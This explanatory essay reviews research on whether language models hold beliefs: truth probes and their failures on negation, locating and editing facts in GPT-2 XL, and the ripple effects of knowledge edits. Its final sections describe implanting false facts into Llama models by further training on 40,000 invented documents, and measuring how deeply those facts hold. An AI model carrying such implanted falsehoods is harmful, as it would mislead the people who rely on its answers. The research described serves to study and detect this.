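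A more striking result came from the model UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. If the probe was detecting a belief, that belief persisted even though the prompt changed the model's answers. But most of the models answered just as accurately after the misleading prompt, so this contrast comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

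### What the probes had found

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on a version of Llama with 33 billion parameters. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that detects what the model takes to be true should mark the negation of a true sentence as false.

| Probe with labels, last layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
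|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The probes stayed close to guessing even after extra training on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic. A probe that ignored "not" would have been wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it would have scored about 17% on the facts. The actual score of 40.8% suggests that the probes instead relied on a feature that matched truth in the original sentences but did not reliably match it in the negated ones.

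The method without labels did no better. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although its loss was close to zero. In the last layer it gave sentences without "not" an average of 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.04. These averages satisfy the consistency and confidence terms almost perfectly, but the probe had only learned to detect negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this.

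More varied training sentences might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper one would remain. They compare it to a program that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so calls a cow on a beach a camel. Experimenters can only label sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and among these, "true" picks out the same sentences as "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists". Removing the labels doesn't help, because the logical constraints used instead fit too many properties. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and widely believed, added to the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is always 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the most prominent difference left after subtracting the averages need not be knowledge.

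Researchers have kept using these probes, but doubts about them persist. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts Azaria and Mitchell's probe to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and choosing the highest. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on reworded and otherwise altered statements and concluded that the representations they read rely on superficial resemblance. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) cites Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. If that is right, a probe could respond to whether the model has stored something about a subject, and so give a familiar falsehood a high score.

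### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four standards for deciding whether a pattern in the vectors counts as a belief. A pattern can meet each standard to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that the pattern be mostly right about things the model was in a position to learn. False beliefs are possible, but a pattern that was usually wrong could not help explain why the model performs well. Davidson similarly assumed that someone interpreting a stranger's speech has to start by supposing that most of the stranger's beliefs are true. Probes have met the accuracy requirement for simple facts in several models.

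Coherence requires the pattern to treat logically related sentences consistently. It should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and it should also work for compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The probes of 2022 and 2023 failed this requirement on negated sentences, and the 2025 findings on altered statements suggest that the problem remains.

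Uniformity requires that the same pattern, read the same way, work for every subject. This is partly a practical requirement, because a probe that worked only for cities could not reveal what a model believes about medicine. The evidence is mixed. Azaria and Mitchell's probe worked on new topics, though its accuracy for OPT ranged from about 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak evidence against uniformity. In one experiment, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences.

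The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the pattern when it works out what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann use an example to show why a readable pattern is not enough. An uncle is always wrong about the stock market, so his niece can make accurate forecasts by reversing his tips. But her forecasts are not his beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own. Similarly, researchers train a probe to predict the truth from whatever the vectors contain, but the model may never use that information in the same way.

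An experimenter can test whether the model uses a pattern by changing that pattern. In an experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, the model judges whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true while the experimenters shift the model's vectors from the direction for truth towards the direction for falsity. If the judgements get systematically worse, the pattern contributed to them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a feature that merely accompanied truth in the training sentences would not affect the answer unless the model used it.

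But the shift might only have made the model favour the word "false". A better test would ask the model for something else that depends on the belief. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If experimenters reverse its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should stop recommending the umbrella. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein found no comprehensive test of this kind. Later work has tested use differently, by changing particular facts and following the effects. Probes have clearly met only the accuracy standard, and only on simple facts. None of these experiments found a single pattern that meets all four standards.

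### Locating and rewriting a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where a model stores a single fact, rather than for a general mark of truth. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately.

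Their tracing method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". On the first run, the experimenters save all the vectors. On the next, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the start, so that the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely. On the last run they add the noise again, but restore one saved vector at one token and layer. The effect of that vector $h$ is

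$$P_{\text{noise, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in the 15th layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks act as a memory that takes in a vector representing the subject (the key) and outputs a vector carrying facts about it (the value).

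They tested this by rewriting a fact. To place the Space Needle in Paris, they first computed its key, $k_*$, by averaging over 50 short texts that ended with its name. They then searched for a value, $v_*$, that made "Paris" the likely answer without changing how the model continued "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they altered one matrix, $W$, in one feed-forward network so that it would turn the key into the new value:

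$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is used to reduce the edit's effect on them. Suppose, for simplicity, that keys have two entries, $C$ makes no difference, and the Space Needle has the key (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) then keeps its old value, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. An edit can therefore also affect subjects that the model represents in a similar way.

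Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time, each replacing a true answer with a false one. The table shows the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the desired answer than to the alternative.

| | False answer, wording used for the edit | False answer, other wordings | True answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
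| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing by key and value | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing a single matrix in GPT-2 XL changed its answer to many wordings of a question and left its answers about most similar subjects unchanged. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for the first vaccine. For a representationalist, such changes across wordings are better evidence of belief than consistent answers, since separate habits for each wording would not all change together. But the edit did not supply the details about Lister and the vaccine, and the model may have been writing what usually follows a doctor's name. The edits also worked in only one direction. Changing where the model placed the Space Needle did not change which landmark it named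 for a city, much as GPT-3 could not reverse the facts about Daphne Barrington.

A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where the experimenters made the change, since a change elsewhere might have had the same effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that such an experiment doesn't show whether changing that component is necessary, or whether changing another would have worked better.

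### Whether related facts change too

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris to a team in Miami, his league and country of residence also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents 5,000 factual edits with questions about such consequences. Some questions require a logical step, such as inferring that if the musician Prince gains a brother, the brother gains Prince as a sibling. Others combine the new fact with an old one, such as the brother's profession, or check that Prince still has the same mother.

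Three editing methods, tried on five models, usually changed the chosen fact but did badly on most tests of its consequences. Larger models did somewhat better. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the parameters, worked best. Models could therefore infer many of these consequences from a fact in the prompt, so the failures after editing suggest that the edits did not store the fact in a form the model could use as widely.

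That reading assumes that the experimenter knows what should have changed. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that often nobody knows this. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. If it learns that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that the species is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. A reasonable response also depends on what the model already believed and who is supplying the information. An edit that changes the Space Needle's location to London comes with no source or supporting evidence, so a sensible person might not accept it.

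An edit may also change the probability a model assigns to a claim without changing the confidence it states. For example, an edit that raises the probability of the title of Beyoncé's latest album from 80% to 95% may leave the model still writing that it is 80% sure. And if a model only simulates the people who wrote its training text, as Andreas suggested, it is unclear whose belief an edit should change. A failed edit could then be due to a poor method, an incoherent model, or a model that simulates different writers rather than holding one consistent view.

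Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world, in which, for example, graduates of an architecture school were likely to be architects. They could then calculate what a Bayesian with the same evidence would conclude from each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian's. This method provides a clear right answer for each edit, but it tests a model trained on a small artificial world rather than on the text that GPT-3 learned from.

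### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a false fact: putting it in the prompt with persuasive instructions, editing the model's parameters directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages during this training so that the model would not bring up the fact everywhere. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant that had already been post-trained.

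The experimenters measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first, generality, is whether the model applies the fact in other tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second, robustness, is whether the model still treats the fact as true when challenged. The experimenters told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Third, they used probes to compare the model's internal representations of the implanted facts with those of things it had learned in the usual way.

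Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting produced facts that the model applied widely but often abandoned when challenged. The model used facts from the documents in code and estimates, and it kept most of them when challenged. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a model recalled that 350°F is the usual recommendation and still settled on 450°F. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law in physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a text. By Schwitzgebel's conditions, it would be hard to say that this model believed either law.

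The probe results also count against treating a probe's classification as a belief. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. It classified most of the prompted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, just as it did with facts from the documents. Yet it was the prompted facts that the model abandoned when someone questioned them. A probe can evidently classify a statement as true when the model is only following its prompt.

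A stricter test used a smaller Llama model in which the experimenters had implanted 20 true and 20 false facts. They trained probes to find any single direction that separated the false facts from true statements, and tested each probe on a fact it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed every one about events after the model's original training, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join BRICS, and three of the five about recent events before that date. Those were the most plausible facts, and this method could not distinguish them from real knowledge. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes seem to have used this difference. They also responded to a feature for hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model held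 some of the implausible facts more as suppositions.

The model was trained on the documents to predict the next token, as GPT-3 was. So predicting varied text about a false claim was enough, in this model, to change the code it wrote, its estimates and the side it took in an argument. However, the documents spelled out many of the claim's implications, and the model may have learned some of these separately rather than deriving them from one stored state. This is a less plausible explanation for estimates several steps removed from the claim. The experimenters also began with a trained assistant. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, post-training could already have given it truth as a goal, whereas the GPT-3 of 2020 might only have learned to imitate another kind of text from the same documents.
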